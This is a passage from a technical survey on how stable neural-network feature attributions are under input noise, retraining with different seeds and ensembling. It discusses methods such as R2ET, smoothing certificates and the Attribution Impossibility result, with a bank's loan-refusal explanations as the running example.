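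The combined scores make the top-K sets look more stable than they were. Averaged over all the changes on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients had a Jaccard index of 0.060, meaning an overlap of at most 0.11. Its rescaled Spearman correlation of 0.603 is only 0.21 on the usual scale. Grad-CAM had a Jaccard index of 0.314, meaning an overlap of at most 0.48. These overlaps are far above the chance level, which is below 0.001, but on average most of the top 100 values were still different. The averages are approximate at best, since the main paper gives Grad-CAM a combined score of 0.722 on ImageNet, which is lower than its lowest average for any single network, 0.790.

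Rotating the images gave lower scores than adding noise, between 0.47 and 0.50 for Integrated Gradients. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that tests that use only noise overestimate stability. But they did not rotate the maps back before comparing them, so a map that correctly followed the object to its new position would also score lower. The results for the other two data sets are harder to interpret because the networks kept their ImageNet classes for CIFAR-10 and had a new, apparently untrained output layer for MS-COCO. The suite did not test the plain gradient.

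### Training networks to keep their top features

The curvature radius grows if the margin widens or the curvature falls, and a developer can train a network for both. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, propose a method called R2ET that does this. They start from the gap between two features' scores,

$$h(x, i, j) = a_i(x) - a_j(x)$$

where $a_i$ is the signed derivative of the predicted class's probability. They then define the ranking thickness of the pair as the average gap over nearby inputs. A random perturbed input $x'$ is joined to $x$ by a straight line, and the gap is averaged along it:

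$$\Theta(i, j) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\int_0^1 h\big(x + t(x' - x),\, i, j\big)\,dt\right]$$

The thickness of a top-K set is the average of $\Theta(i, j)$ over all $K(n-K)$ pairs of a feature in the set and a feature outside it. For perturbations of length at most $\varepsilon$, Chen and colleagues give the lower bound

$$\Theta(i, j) \ge h(x, i, j) - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\|H_i(x) - H_j(x)\|$$

The set can change even when the thickness is positive, because an average can be positive while some of its terms are negative. For $x_1^2 + 3x_2$ at $(2, 2)$, the gap is 1 and the rows of the Hessian differ by 2, so the bound stays positive up to $\varepsilon = 1$, but the order already changes at a distance of 0.5. If $x_1$ falls by 0.8, the gap shrinks steadily from 1 to −0.6 and averages 0.2 along the way. Averaging over pairs also hides near-ties, since gaps of 0.01 and 0.99 average 0.5.

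The bound also uses the Hessian only at $x$, so it cannot hold as stated for a ReLU network. In the example with the jump, at $x_1 = 0.999$, the second feature leads by 1 and the Hessian is zero, so the bound gives a thickness of at least 1. But if the perturbation raises $x_1$ to 2, the average gap is close to −1.

R2ET uses the bound as a guide for training. It adds two terms to the usual classification loss:

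$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{i \le K}\sum_{j > K} h(x, i, j)\Big] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\|H(x)\|\big]$$

The first term, weighted by $\lambda_1$, rewards wide gaps, and the second, weighted by $\lambda_2$, penalises curvature. Chen and colleagues also tried training on the ratio of gap to curvature, which is closer to the radius derived above, but the training hardly converged.

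They then searched for input changes that would push features out of the top-K set without changing the prediction. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ranking Explanations*, a shorter version of the work, limit the length of these changes to 5 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for the other data sets. The top-K sets before and after had these overlaps, in percent, with $K = 8$ for the three tabular data sets and $K = 50$ for the rest:

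| Training | Adult (table) | Bank (table) | COMPAS (table) | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (photos) | ADHD (brain networks) | BP (brain networks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU network | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 | 69.4 |
| Softplus instead of ReLU | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 | 68.7 |
| Curvature penalty only (estimated) | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
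| Wide gaps only | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 | 70.9 |
| R2ET, both terms | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 71.5 |

R2ET helped most on MNIST and ADHD, but on the Bank data it did slightly worse than leaving the network untreated. Penalising curvature alone lowered the overlap on all three tabular datasets. Softplus worked very well on those datasets but did not help on the brain networks. None of the treatments is reliably best, so a developer would have to compare them on their own data. The networks with the greatest thickness usually had the most stable sets, which suggests that thickness is a useful training target, although it does not guarantee stability.

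The results also depend on the objective used to choose the perturbation. When Chen and colleagues searched for changes that maximised the Euclidean distance between the two maps, the ordinary network kept 81% of its top features on ADHD instead of 46%. A robustness test based on that distance would have missed most of the instability in the top-K set.

Because R2ET produces a new network, it can make future explanations more stable, but it cannot stabilize the explanation of a loan decision that an earlier network made.

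### Changing the attribution method instead

Myana and colleagues leave the network as it is and change how Integrated Gradients combines gradients along the path. At each step, Myana and colleagues divide the change in the output among the features, giving feature $i$ the share

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where $g_i$ is its derivative at that step and $\tau$ is the temperature. A high temperature makes the shares nearly equal, so a spike in one derivative has little effect. The name of the method, entropy-regularized Integrated Gradients, comes from the fact that these shares are the most even ones possible for a required level of average squared gradient.

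They tested 100 ImageNet photographs with 50 random perturbations each, changing every input value by at most 0.1. For ResNet101, the largest changes were:

| Method | Change in the map | Relative change in the map ÷ relative change in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102.3 |
| Entropy-regularized Integrated Gradients | 0.000086 | 1.07 |

The new method is about 8,000 times as stable as Integrated Gradients by the first measure. It is 28 times as stable by the second, which allows for the size of the scores, though that figure drops to about four for the transformer ViT-Base. SmoothGrad is five times as stable as Integrated Gradients by the first measure but less than a third as stable by the second.

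Neither measure compares top-K sets, and a large improvement in both need not make the sets more stable. When $g_i^2/\tau$ is small for every feature, the difference between two shares is approximately

$$w_i - w_j \approx \frac{g_i^2 - g_j^2}{n\tau}$$

Doubling $\tau$ then halves the effect of noise on this difference but also halves the margin, so it takes the same amount of noise to change the ranking. As $\tau$ grows without bound, the feature scores all approach the same value, and the map becomes very stable but useless. The recommended temperature of 3 is partly meant to avoid this. At that temperature, the method does about as well as the best competitor on faithfulness tests that use only the ranking, but its top-K overlap under noise would still need to be measured.

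### Certificates for smoothed maps

Averaging saliency scores over input noise can guarantee that small input changes leave the top-K set unchanged, even for a ReLU network. Suppose a method scores every feature between 0 and 1, and these scores are averaged over Gaussian input noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Moving the input by a distance $\rho$ then changes each averaged score by at most $\rho/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.4\rho/\sigma$, however abruptly the original scores jump. By the half-margin condition, the top-K set of an averaged map with margin $m$ cannot change if $\rho$ is below about $1.25\,m\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $m = 0.01$, this radius is 0.0019.

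Because an image has so many near-ties, Levine and colleagues guarantee a minimum overlap instead of the exact set. Let $\bar h_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th highest averaged score and $\Phi$ again the normal distribution function. If

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar h_{[i]}\big) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge \bar h_{[2K-i]}$$

then at least $i$ of the top $K$ features stay in the set under every perturbation of length up to $\rho$. For $K = 5$ and $i = 4$, the condition compares the fourth score with the sixth. If the fourth is 0.90 and $\rho/\sigma$ is 0.2, the left side is 0.81, so the guarantee holds when the sixth score is no higher than that.

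Suppose instead that fewer than $i$ of the original features remained. Then one of the top $i$ must have dropped out, and at least $K - i + 1$ new features must have come in from below rank $K$. The lowest of these originally ranked $2K - i + 1$ or worse and would now be ahead of the feature that dropped out, which the condition rules out. The argument also works with $\bar h_{[2K-i+1]}$ on the right side. This change matters for $i = K$, where the published condition compares the K-th score with itself and can never hold for a positive $\rho$. The changed condition compares the K-th score with the next score down.

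In practice a program must estimate the averages from a finite number of noisy copies. For an ImageNet image and the usual 50 copies, Levine and colleagues calculate that the two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. They therefore used 8,192 copies, but rescaled SmoothGrad maps still gave no useful guarantee because most of their averaged scores lie too close together. They had to change the map to one they call sparsified SmoothGrad. In each noisy copy, a fixed share of the pixels with the largest gradients score 1 and the rest score 0, so a pixel's averaged score is the fraction of copies in which it scores 1.

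This version gave meaningful guarantees on ImageNet for the top 20% of values at a radius of 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1. That radius allows a change of only about eight grey levels in one colour value of one pixel, or about 0.02 grey levels in every value. Rounding an image to 256 levels per colour is a much larger perturbation, with a length of about 0.44.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They mark the top share of pixels by saliency in each noisy copy of the input. They certify a pixel as important if it is marked in more than 75% of copies, and as unimportant if it is unmarked in more than 75%. Otherwise they leave it uncertified. With noise of 0.15, a certified pixel keeps its status in most noisy copies of any input within a radius of $0.15 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.75)$, or about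 0.10. They estimate the percentages from 100 copies and require 99.9% confidence.

The certification tests covered 12 attribution methods, five ImageNet networks and 100 images. At the input layer of ResNet-18, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and guided backpropagation had almost no certifiable pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation did much better, and the best method was RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the prediction changes. Coarser maps from the network's last layer were easier to certify. But the plain gradient at that layer produced an almost constant grid pattern, which was highly certifiable but no better than chance at locating the object.

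All these certificates apply only to the smoothed map. A certificate for a sparsified and averaged gradient would not cover a list that the bank made from the plain gradient, so the bank would have to use the smoothed scores in its letter. It would also need enough noisy copies to keep sampling error small, because the guarantee covers the exact average at the new input, not another party's estimate of it.

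### Whether the prediction survives more features

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* defines stability in terms of the prediction. An explanation is a set of features that the network sees while the others are masked. It is hard stable if adding up to $r$ of the masked features never changes the prediction. Its soft stability is the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. In one example, a vision transformer predicted a loggerhead turtle from the visible parts of a photograph, and adding three more patches changed the prediction to a coral reef.

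Sampling is enough to estimate soft stability for any network. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true share with probability $1 - \delta$ if the number of random additions is at least

$$N = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A sample of 738 random additions is enough to estimate how often an addition changes the prediction, with an error of at most 0.05 and 95% confidence. If none of 59 random additions changes the prediction, one can be 95% confident that at most 5% of all additions would. The paper calls this a certificate of hard stability, although some additions may still change the prediction.

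The image experiments divided each photograph into 196 patches and kept the top 25%. SHAP and LIME gave more stable predictions than the gradient-based methods, which did better than random patches. For the language model RoBERTa, the methods were hard to tell apart.

These results do not show whether a top-K list is reproducible. The plain gradient can select the same patches on every run and under any faint noise, yet revealing three more patches may still change the prediction. Two explanations can also both be hard stable without sharing any patches, if each contains enough of the turtle.

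## Retraining the model with another random seed

The guarantees against input noise assume that the network's weights stay the same. When the bank retrains its network with another seed, all the weights change, and the new network may reject the same applicants while responding to different features.

### Same labels, different gradients

A classifier's labels place almost no limit on its gradients. In the theorem described earlier, Black and colleagues show this by shifting an unrelated bounded function $g$ up or down so that its sign matches every label. With a small constant $c > 0$, the new score is

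$$\hat h(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) - \inf g + c & \text{where the label is positive} \\ g(x) - \sup g - c & \text{where the label is negative} \end{cases}$$

The upper expression is at least $c$ and the lower one is at most $-c$, so every input keeps its label. To make the function continuous across the class boundary, the construction multiplies $\hat h$ by $2d/\varepsilon$ wherever the distance $d$ to the boundary is less than $\varepsilon/2$. Outside this strip, which can be made arbitrarily thin, the gradient is that of $g$.

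For example, let the original score be $x_1$, with $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and choose $g = x_2$ and $c = 0.1$. The new score is $x_2 + 0.1$ where $x_1$ is positive and $x_2 - 1.1$ where it is negative. The label still depends only on $x_1$, but the gradient outside the strip changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, so the plain gradient ranks the wrong feature first.

Integrated Gradients avoids this error if its path crosses the boundary. From the baseline $(-1, 0.5)$ to the input $(1, 0.5)$, the new score rises from −0.6 to 0.6, and the method attributes all of the difference to $x_1$. If both ends of the path lie on the same side of the boundary and outside the strip, it attributes all of the difference to $x_2$ instead.

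The construction works because it only has to preserve labels. If two networks give equal scores throughout an open region (one that contains a small ball around each of its points), their gradients are also equal there, because a derivative depends only on nearby values. The valid records in a table often contain no such region. Suppose three columns record whether an applicant owns a home, rents or lives rent-free, and exactly one of them is 1. A linear model with weights $(0.5, 0.1, -0.2)$ on these columns gives every valid record the same score as one with weights $(1.5, 1.1, 0.8)$ and an intercept lower by 1. But the second model has much larger derivatives for housing, which may push other features out of the top five.

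Scores that are merely close allow the gradients to differ even in an open region. Adding $0.001\sin(1000x_2)$ to a score changes it by at most 0.001, but changes the derivative for $x_2$ by up to 1. Only a limit on curvature rules this out. Suppose the scores $f_1$ and $f_2$ differ by at most $\eta$ around an input, and the Hessian of each has norm at most $L$ there. Move a distance $r$ from the input in the direction of the gradient difference, and the same distance the opposite way. Between the two ends, $f_1 - f_2$ changes by at most $2\eta$. The gradient difference alone would change it by $2r\|\nabla f_1 - \nabla f_2\|$, and curvature can offset at most $2Lr^2$ of that. Dividing by $2r$ and choosing $r = \sqrt{\eta/L}$ gives

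$$\|\nabla f_1 - \nabla f_2\| \le \frac{\eta}{r} + Lr = 2\sqrt{\eta L}$$

The top-K set therefore stays the same if $\eta < m^2/(8L)$. To meet this condition for the bank's network, with a margin $m$ of 0.01 and $L = 0.2$, the scores of the old and new networks would have to agree to within about 0.00006. Two networks can be equally accurate without their scores agreeing nearly that closely.

### Top-five lists across seeds

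To find out how much ordinary training runs differ, Black and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of five tables and 200 on each of two image data sets. They drew 24 networks per table at random and compared all 276 pairs by their plain gradients. For the images they used 10 networks and 40 pairs. In a separate series they kept the seed fixed and left out a single training record. The average overlaps of the top five features were:

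| Data | Chance | Different inputs, same network | Same input, different seeds | Same input, one training record left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Seizure (brain recordings) | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Warfarin (drug doses) | not stated | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Adult (income) | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
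| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Colon (tissue images) | below 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

A network retrained with another random seed can keep most of its top five features or lose nearly all of them, depending on the data. On German Credit, two networks shared an average of 1.35 of their top five features for the same applicant. One network's lists for two different applicants shared 1.0, so features that rank highly for applicants in general could account for about three quarters of the agreement across seeds. On Seizure, two networks' lists for the same recording agreed slightly less than one network's lists for different recordings. But on Adult, two networks shared about four of the five features for the same person, far more than the 2.3 shared by one network's lists for different people.

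Two details may make explanations on German Credit look less reproducible than they are. Each category had its own column, which turned the 20 attributes into 61 columns, so two lists that name different columns for the same attribute count as disagreeing. Black and colleagues also do not report excluding pairs of networks that gave different labels, whose explanations should differ. At least two of the 24 networks disagreed about the label for 57% of the German test applicants.

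The networks were small. The German Credit and Seizure networks had three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 16 neurons, and the other networks for tabular data had one or two layers. The results date from 2021 and may not hold for large modern networks, but they are directly relevant to a bank that trains a small network on tabular data.

### Initialization noise in image gradients

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, studied larger image networks. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18 from different random weights on Imagenette, ten classes of ImageNet photographs at 128 by 128 pixels. The copies reached accuracies of 87.4 to 89.1%. For each photograph, Woerl and colleagues computed the average gradient map $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each pixel across copies, and divided the length of one by the length of the other:

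$$s = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

The average for ResNet18 on these photographs was 0.59, so the noise from training was about 70% larger than the part the copies shared. Across the data sets and networks in the main comparison, the averages ranged from 0.44 to 0.59. For a photograph of a golf ball, two copies highlighted areas that hardly overlapped.

This ratio also gives a rough estimate of the similarity between two networks. The inner product of two maps averages $\|\mu\|^2$, and the squared length of each averages $\|\mu\|^2 + \|\sigma\|^2$, so their cosine similarity is about

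$$\frac{s^2}{1 + s^2}$$

This is 0.26 for $s = 0.59$ and 0.16 for $s = 0.44$. Woerl and colleagues did not measure top-K overlap, but with a cosine this low, the lists of top-K pixels are unlikely to match.

$s$ was unrelated to the quality of the prediction, so the noise did not come from a few poor predictions. A slower, more conventional training method raised $s$ only to 0.79. The noise increased with network depth and decreased with width. SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME all varied with the seed, some more than the plain gradient. SmoothGrad removes fluctuations around one input in one network, but it cannot remove a real difference between two networks.

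In another test, all the networks started from the same weights and differed only in the random choices made during training, mainly the order of the examples. The ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830. The variance relative to the shared signal fell by about 30%, so most of the noise remained. The true reduction may be smaller, because anything the networks have in common due to their shared starting weights counts as signal.

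### Networks with the same accuracy

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* tests whether explanations agree better among only the most accurate networks, and it separates the sources of randomness. For each of three tabular and two image data sets, it trained pools of 100 networks in which only the initial weights, only the order of the examples, only dropout, or all three varied. It then kept the networks whose accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best in the pool, with tolerances ranging from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. It compared two explanations only when both networks predicted the same class.

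On the tabular data, varying the initial weights generally gave the lowest overlap between top-K sets. Varying everything gave similar results, while changing only the order of the examples or only dropout gave higher overlap. The pattern was the same for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which covers parts of the input. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path, but this evidently did not remove the effect of the initial weights. The study charts the overlaps but gives no exact values for Integrated Gradients.

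For images, the four kinds of randomness differed less, and a stricter accuracy tolerance hardly changed the overlap. A bank therefore cannot rely on discarding its less accurate retrained networks to get a reproducible explanation. The study suggests that chance agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10 because the top 10% contains about 307 values. But the expected overlap of random sets is also 10% for tabular data, so chance cannot explain a higher average overlap on CIFAR-10.

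Fixing the initial weights would make a bank's successive lists of important features more alike, at least on tabular data, but the first list would be no better a guide to what makes applicants risky, since another set of initial weights would have been just as good a choice. The seed used to train a network that refuses an applicant is still worth recording, because it may allow an auditor to retrain the same network.

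### Where explanations did agree

The tissue images in Black and colleagues' experiment are an exception to the poor agreement on images. Their top five pixels had an overlap of 0.63, compared with 0.26 for clothing, and the full maps had a Pearson correlation of 0.92. The tissue networks started from a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, while nothing indicates that the clothing networks were pretrained. Shared pretrained weights probably reduce the seed's effect, although the images and architectures also differed.

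In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) also started from pretrained weights. Their method, OSCAR, tests whether a network relies on a sensitive attribute, such as gender when the task is to recognise blond hair. It divides each Grad-CAM map into blocks, ranks the blocks by their average score, and takes each block's median rank over the test images. It then correlates these median ranks with those of a network trained to recognise gender. A third network, trained on balanced data, serves as a reference. When Achara and colleagues retrained all three networks with several seeds on photographs of faces, the main correlations barely changed.

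This is good evidence that a claim about a whole data set can still hold after retraining, but weak evidence about the explanation of a single face. The profile combines 1,000 cropped and roughly aligned test images, so much of the variation in individual maps averages out. Achara and colleagues also compared the correlation between two different networks' profiles across runs, rather than the same network's profiles across seeds. Both profiles could change with the seed while their correlation stayed the same.

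*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* compares individual decisions across four seeds for each of six route planners. The planners agreed on the most important stop in 50 to 52% of cases, far above chance with 50 customers. They agreed more often on the dominant family of features, such as time windows or vehicle capacity, but how often depended on the type of planner. Agreement was 95 to 99% for planners with a standard attention encoder. For those with a graph encoder, it was 81 to 89% when the program ruled out infeasible stops in advance and about 63% when the planner had to learn to avoid them.

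The high figures are hard to interpret because the study does not report the baseline agreement between different decisions. Capacity, for example, might dominate almost every decision by every planner, in which case even explanations of different decisions would agree closely. The results also depend on the method. For the attention planners, the plain gradient gave the largest share to capacity and demand, while Integrated Gradients gave it to time windows. A dispatcher could therefore get reproducible answers from both methods that contradict each other. The figures for individual stops are oddly uniform across such different planners, so they need confirmation.

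### Why coarser units have larger margins

Combining features into groups leaves fewer scores in the same range, which widens the gaps between them. It also averages out some of the noise. Suppose 200 features have scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, so that neighbours are 0.002 apart, and retraining adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each. Averaging the scores in 20 groups of ten, with similar scores in each group, puts neighbouring groups 0.02 apart and reduces the noise to $0.02/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.006. The gap between neighbours grows from a tenth of the noise to about three times the noise.

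The gain depends on the grouping. If the program assigns features to groups at random, the group averages lie closer together, and the ratio of margin to noise improves by a factor of about 10 instead of 32. If all the features in a group share the same noise, averaging does not reduce it, but the gaps still widen. Achara and colleagues similarly justify ranking blocks instead of pixels by noting that averaging over a block smooths the noise in individual pixels.

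Grouping features helps even more when importance shifts between features from one network to another. If savings scores 5 and the current account scores 1 in one network, and the scores are reversed in another, the group "money in the bank" scores 6 both times. However, the explanation is less specific, because an applicant who hears that money in the bank mattered does not learn which account to build up.

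The bank should define its groups before looking at the scores, because otherwise it could choose whichever grouping makes the results agree. It should also decide whether to add or average the scores within each group. Adding absolute scores tends to give larger groups higher totals, even when those scores are mostly noise.

### Correlated features and the limits of a full ranking

Retraining can change which of two correlated features ranks as more important. Suppose two columns always contain the same value $x$, and a linear model with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ is trained to predict $4x$. Any weights that add up to 4 give perfect predictions. Because the two inputs are identical, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between the weights stays constant. Weights that start at $(0.3, -0.1)$ end at $(2.2, 1.8)$, and weights that start at $(-0.1,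 0.3)$ end at $(1.8, 2.2)$. The initial weights therefore determine which feature ranks first, regardless of the order of the examples. A network with hidden layers is more complicated, but this may be one reason why initial weights mattered most on the tables.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, derive a general limit from this kind of exchange. They consider rankings of features by their importance to a whole model and define three properties:

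- A faithful ranking puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's own attribution does.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model.
- A complete ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other.

They assume that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, one model scores $j$ higher and another scores $k$ higher. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, say $j$. A stable ranking must then put $j$ first for every model, including the one that scores $k$ higher, so it is not faithful to that model. The same proof applies to the explanation of a single input if the models disagree about which feature scores higher for that input.

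The result depends almost entirely on the assumption. Caraker and colleagues argue that it holds when swapping the two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, including the features' relation to the outcome, and the training procedure favours neither feature. A random seed is then equally likely to rank either feature first, provided exact ties never occur. They acknowledge that their argument for ruling out ties is informal. The result does not apply to training that always reaches the same solution. Ridge regression, for example, gives two identical columns equal weights whatever the seed.

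Correlation alone does not make a ranking a coin toss, because one of the two features may carry more information. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between their average scores across seeds, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the difference from one seed to the next. If the differences are normally distributed, two retrained models disagree about the order with probability

$$2\,\Phi(\Delta/\sigma)\,\big[1 - \Phi(\Delta/\sigma)\big]$$

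If the gap between two features' attributions varies normally across seeds, two retrained models will rank the features in opposite orders 50% of the time when the average gap is zero, 27% when it equals the standard deviation, and about 4% when it is twice the standard deviation. Caraker and colleagues give the example of income and the ratio of debt to income. These features are correlated but not interchangeable, so retrained models could disagree on their order much less than half the time.

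Most of the paper's experiments use SHAP to explain boosted decision trees, but some test neural networks and attention in language models. It reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. For boosted trees, it derives that when two features have correlation $\rho$, the favoured one scores $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as much as the other, with importance measured by split counts. At $\rho = 0.9$ the formula gives 5.3, but the observed ratio was only 1.3 for trees of depth three. According to the paper, the ratio for neural networks depends on the architecture, and it gives no formula for them. A proof assistant checked the main theorem, which confirms the logic but not that a given network and data set meet the assumption.

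### Averaging over an ensemble

Averaging the attributions of several retrained networks reduces the part that depends on the seed. For $n$ independently trained networks, the squared ratio $s^2$ grows to $ns^2$, so two such averages have a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{ns^2}{1 + ns^2}$$

With the ratio of 0.59 from Woerl and colleagues, this value rises from 0.26 for single networks to about 0.9 for averages of 30 networks. Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging tens of networks. Black and colleagues report that ensembles of up to 20 networks roughly doubled the agreement between attributions on their main measures.

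The number needed for a particular pair of features depends on the gap between them. Caraker and colleagues give the minimum as

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The constant is 1.645 squared, which corresponds to a 5% chance that the average puts the pair in the wrong order. A gap of half a standard deviation requires 11 networks, and a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation requires 271. They also claim that averaging 25 networks reduces disagreement between averages to below 1%, but by the normal approximation this holds only for gaps of at least about half a standard deviation.

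As with repeated runs on one network, averaging over retrained models cannot rank two features that are truly interchangeable. A program that sorts features by their averages will order such a pair by chance, so it has to test whether the difference is large enough to count and otherwise report a tie. Caraker and colleagues test the differences across at least five models.

Training 30 small networks on tabular data takes little compute. For a large image or language model, the same procedure could take more compute than the original development, so only a few seeds may be practical. An average can also hide disagreement between models, so the 2026 study of stochasticity recommends reporting the standard deviation across models, or how often each feature appears in a top-K set.

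### Abstaining on unstable inputs

Black and colleagues propose an ensemble that sometimes declines to answer. Each network votes for a class, and the ensemble answers only if the leading class passes the two-sided test that Hung and Fithian applied to the leader of the Iowa poll. With two classes and a 5% threshold, at least nine of ten networks must agree, or 15 of 20. An ensemble of five can never answer, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 6.25%. When the ensemble answers, the probability that its answer differs from the most common prediction over all possible seeds is at most 5%.

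In the experiments, whenever two ensembles of ten or more networks both labeled an input, they gave it the same label. With 20 networks, the ensembles abstained on 16.5% of German applicants, whose applications someone still has to decide, and on 1.4 to 3.6% of inputs in the other data sets. Their accuracy was about 80% on the German applicants they labeled, compared with 75% for an ordinary ensemble on all German applicants.

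The guarantee covers the predicted label but not its explanation. All 20 networks can reject the same applicant, each with a different explanation. Abstaining improved the agreement of attributions on German Credit, where many predictions were in doubt, but an input can pass the vote and still have an unstable top-five list. A program should therefore test the list separately and withhold it if it varies too much between networks.

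### Orderings that every good model supports

A program can report only the comparisons between features on which all sufficiently accurate models agree, instead of withholding the whole explanation. This gives a partial order, in which some pairs of features are unranked. Caraker and colleagues credit Laberge and others (2023), who studied consensus among such models, with observing that feature rankings are inherently partial.

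Suppose three equally accurate networks rank five features as follows:

| Rank | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Savings | Duration | Savings |
| 2 | Duration | Savings | Amount |
| 3 | Amount | Amount | Duration |
| 4 | Age | Housing | Age |
| 5 | Housing | Age | Housing |

All three networks rank savings, duration and amount as the top three features, above age and housing. Savings always ranks above amount, but duration's position relative to each of them varies between networks, so no feature is first in all three. The order of age and housing also varies.

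Unanimity becomes less likely as the number of networks grows, because a single exception removes a comparison. If 1% of networks reverse a pair, the probability that all networks agree on it is 82% for 20 networks but only 37% for 100. Requiring only 95% agreement keeps more comparisons, but they may no longer form a consistent order. If 95% of networks rank $A$ above $B$ and 95% rank $B$ above $C$, as few as 90% may rank $A$ above $C$.

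A partial order of features is informative only if the set of good models is limited to those that a stated training recipe can produce. The arbitrary-gradient theorem implies that for any two features, some classifier that assigns exactly the same labels reverses their order almost everywhere. If every accurate function counted as a good model, the models would not all agree on the order of any two features. Networks trained from 20 seeds are a sample of what the stated recipe can produce.

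### Explaining the network that made the decision

An ensemble's explanation describes what models of a given kind tend to learn, not what the single network that refused the applicant learned. If that network relied mainly on savings and most of the others rely on the loan's duration, the average will put duration first, and the letter will give the applicant a reason that did not drive the decision. Caraker and colleagues accept this distinction, and their averaging leaves the deployed model unchanged.

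The average is better when the question is about the data. Woerl and colleagues consider researchers who train a classifier on tissue samples to discover which visual features predict a patient's outcome. The seed is irrelevant to that question, and a feature that only one network uses may be an accident of training.

The objection no longer applies if the bank deploys the ensemble itself. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so if the bank bases its decision on the average score of 25 networks, the average of their signed gradients is the exact gradient of that score. Integrated Gradients can be averaged in the same way if all the networks use the same baseline. The result does not hold for averages of absolute values or for a majority vote, whose gradient is zero wherever it exists. The bank would also have to maintain 25 networks and run all of them for every decision.

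A bank that uses a single network should take the reasons in its refusal letter from that network. It can retrain the network with other seeds and record, for each reason, how many of the new networks' top-five lists include it. If savings appears in 23 of 25 lists and the loan's purpose in 9, the bank has some evidence that savings matters to this kind of model in general. The loan's purpose could still be a true reason for the refusal despite its low count, since the deployed network may well have relied on it.

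## Token and patch attributions in transformers

The retraining experiments on tables and photographs mostly used networks without attention. Language models and many recent image models are transformers, which split text into tokens, or an image into square patches, and represent each piece by an embedding. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors. Layer normalization rescales each vector to a standard size. The attention weights and the scaling factor depend on the input, which changes what gradient times input measures.

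### Why the scores stop adding up

Multiply every input value by a positive number $\alpha$. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f(\alpha x)\Big|_{\alpha=1} = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient-times-input scores therefore add up to the rate at which the output $f(\alpha x)$ changes with the scale $\alpha$, measured at $\alpha = 1$. In a ReLU network without biases, $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$ for any $\alpha > 0$, so the scores add up to exactly $f(x)$.

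Layer normalization removes the scale of its input. It subtracts the average $\bar x$ of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$y_j = \frac{x_j - \bar x}{\sqrt{V + \epsilon}}$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the entries and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Replacing $x$ with $\alpha x$ multiplies the numerator by $\alpha$ and turns $V$ into $\alpha^2 V$. Differentiating at $\alpha = 1$ gives

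$$\frac{dy_j}{d\alpha} = y_j\left(1 - \frac{V}{V+\epsilon}\right) = \frac{\epsilon}{V+\epsilon}\,y_j$$

$$\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\epsilon}{V+\epsilon}\sum_j y_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) derive this equation in *XAI for Transformers* and call the effect a relevance collapse. With $V = 1$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, only a millionth of the total relevance reaches the input of the normalization.

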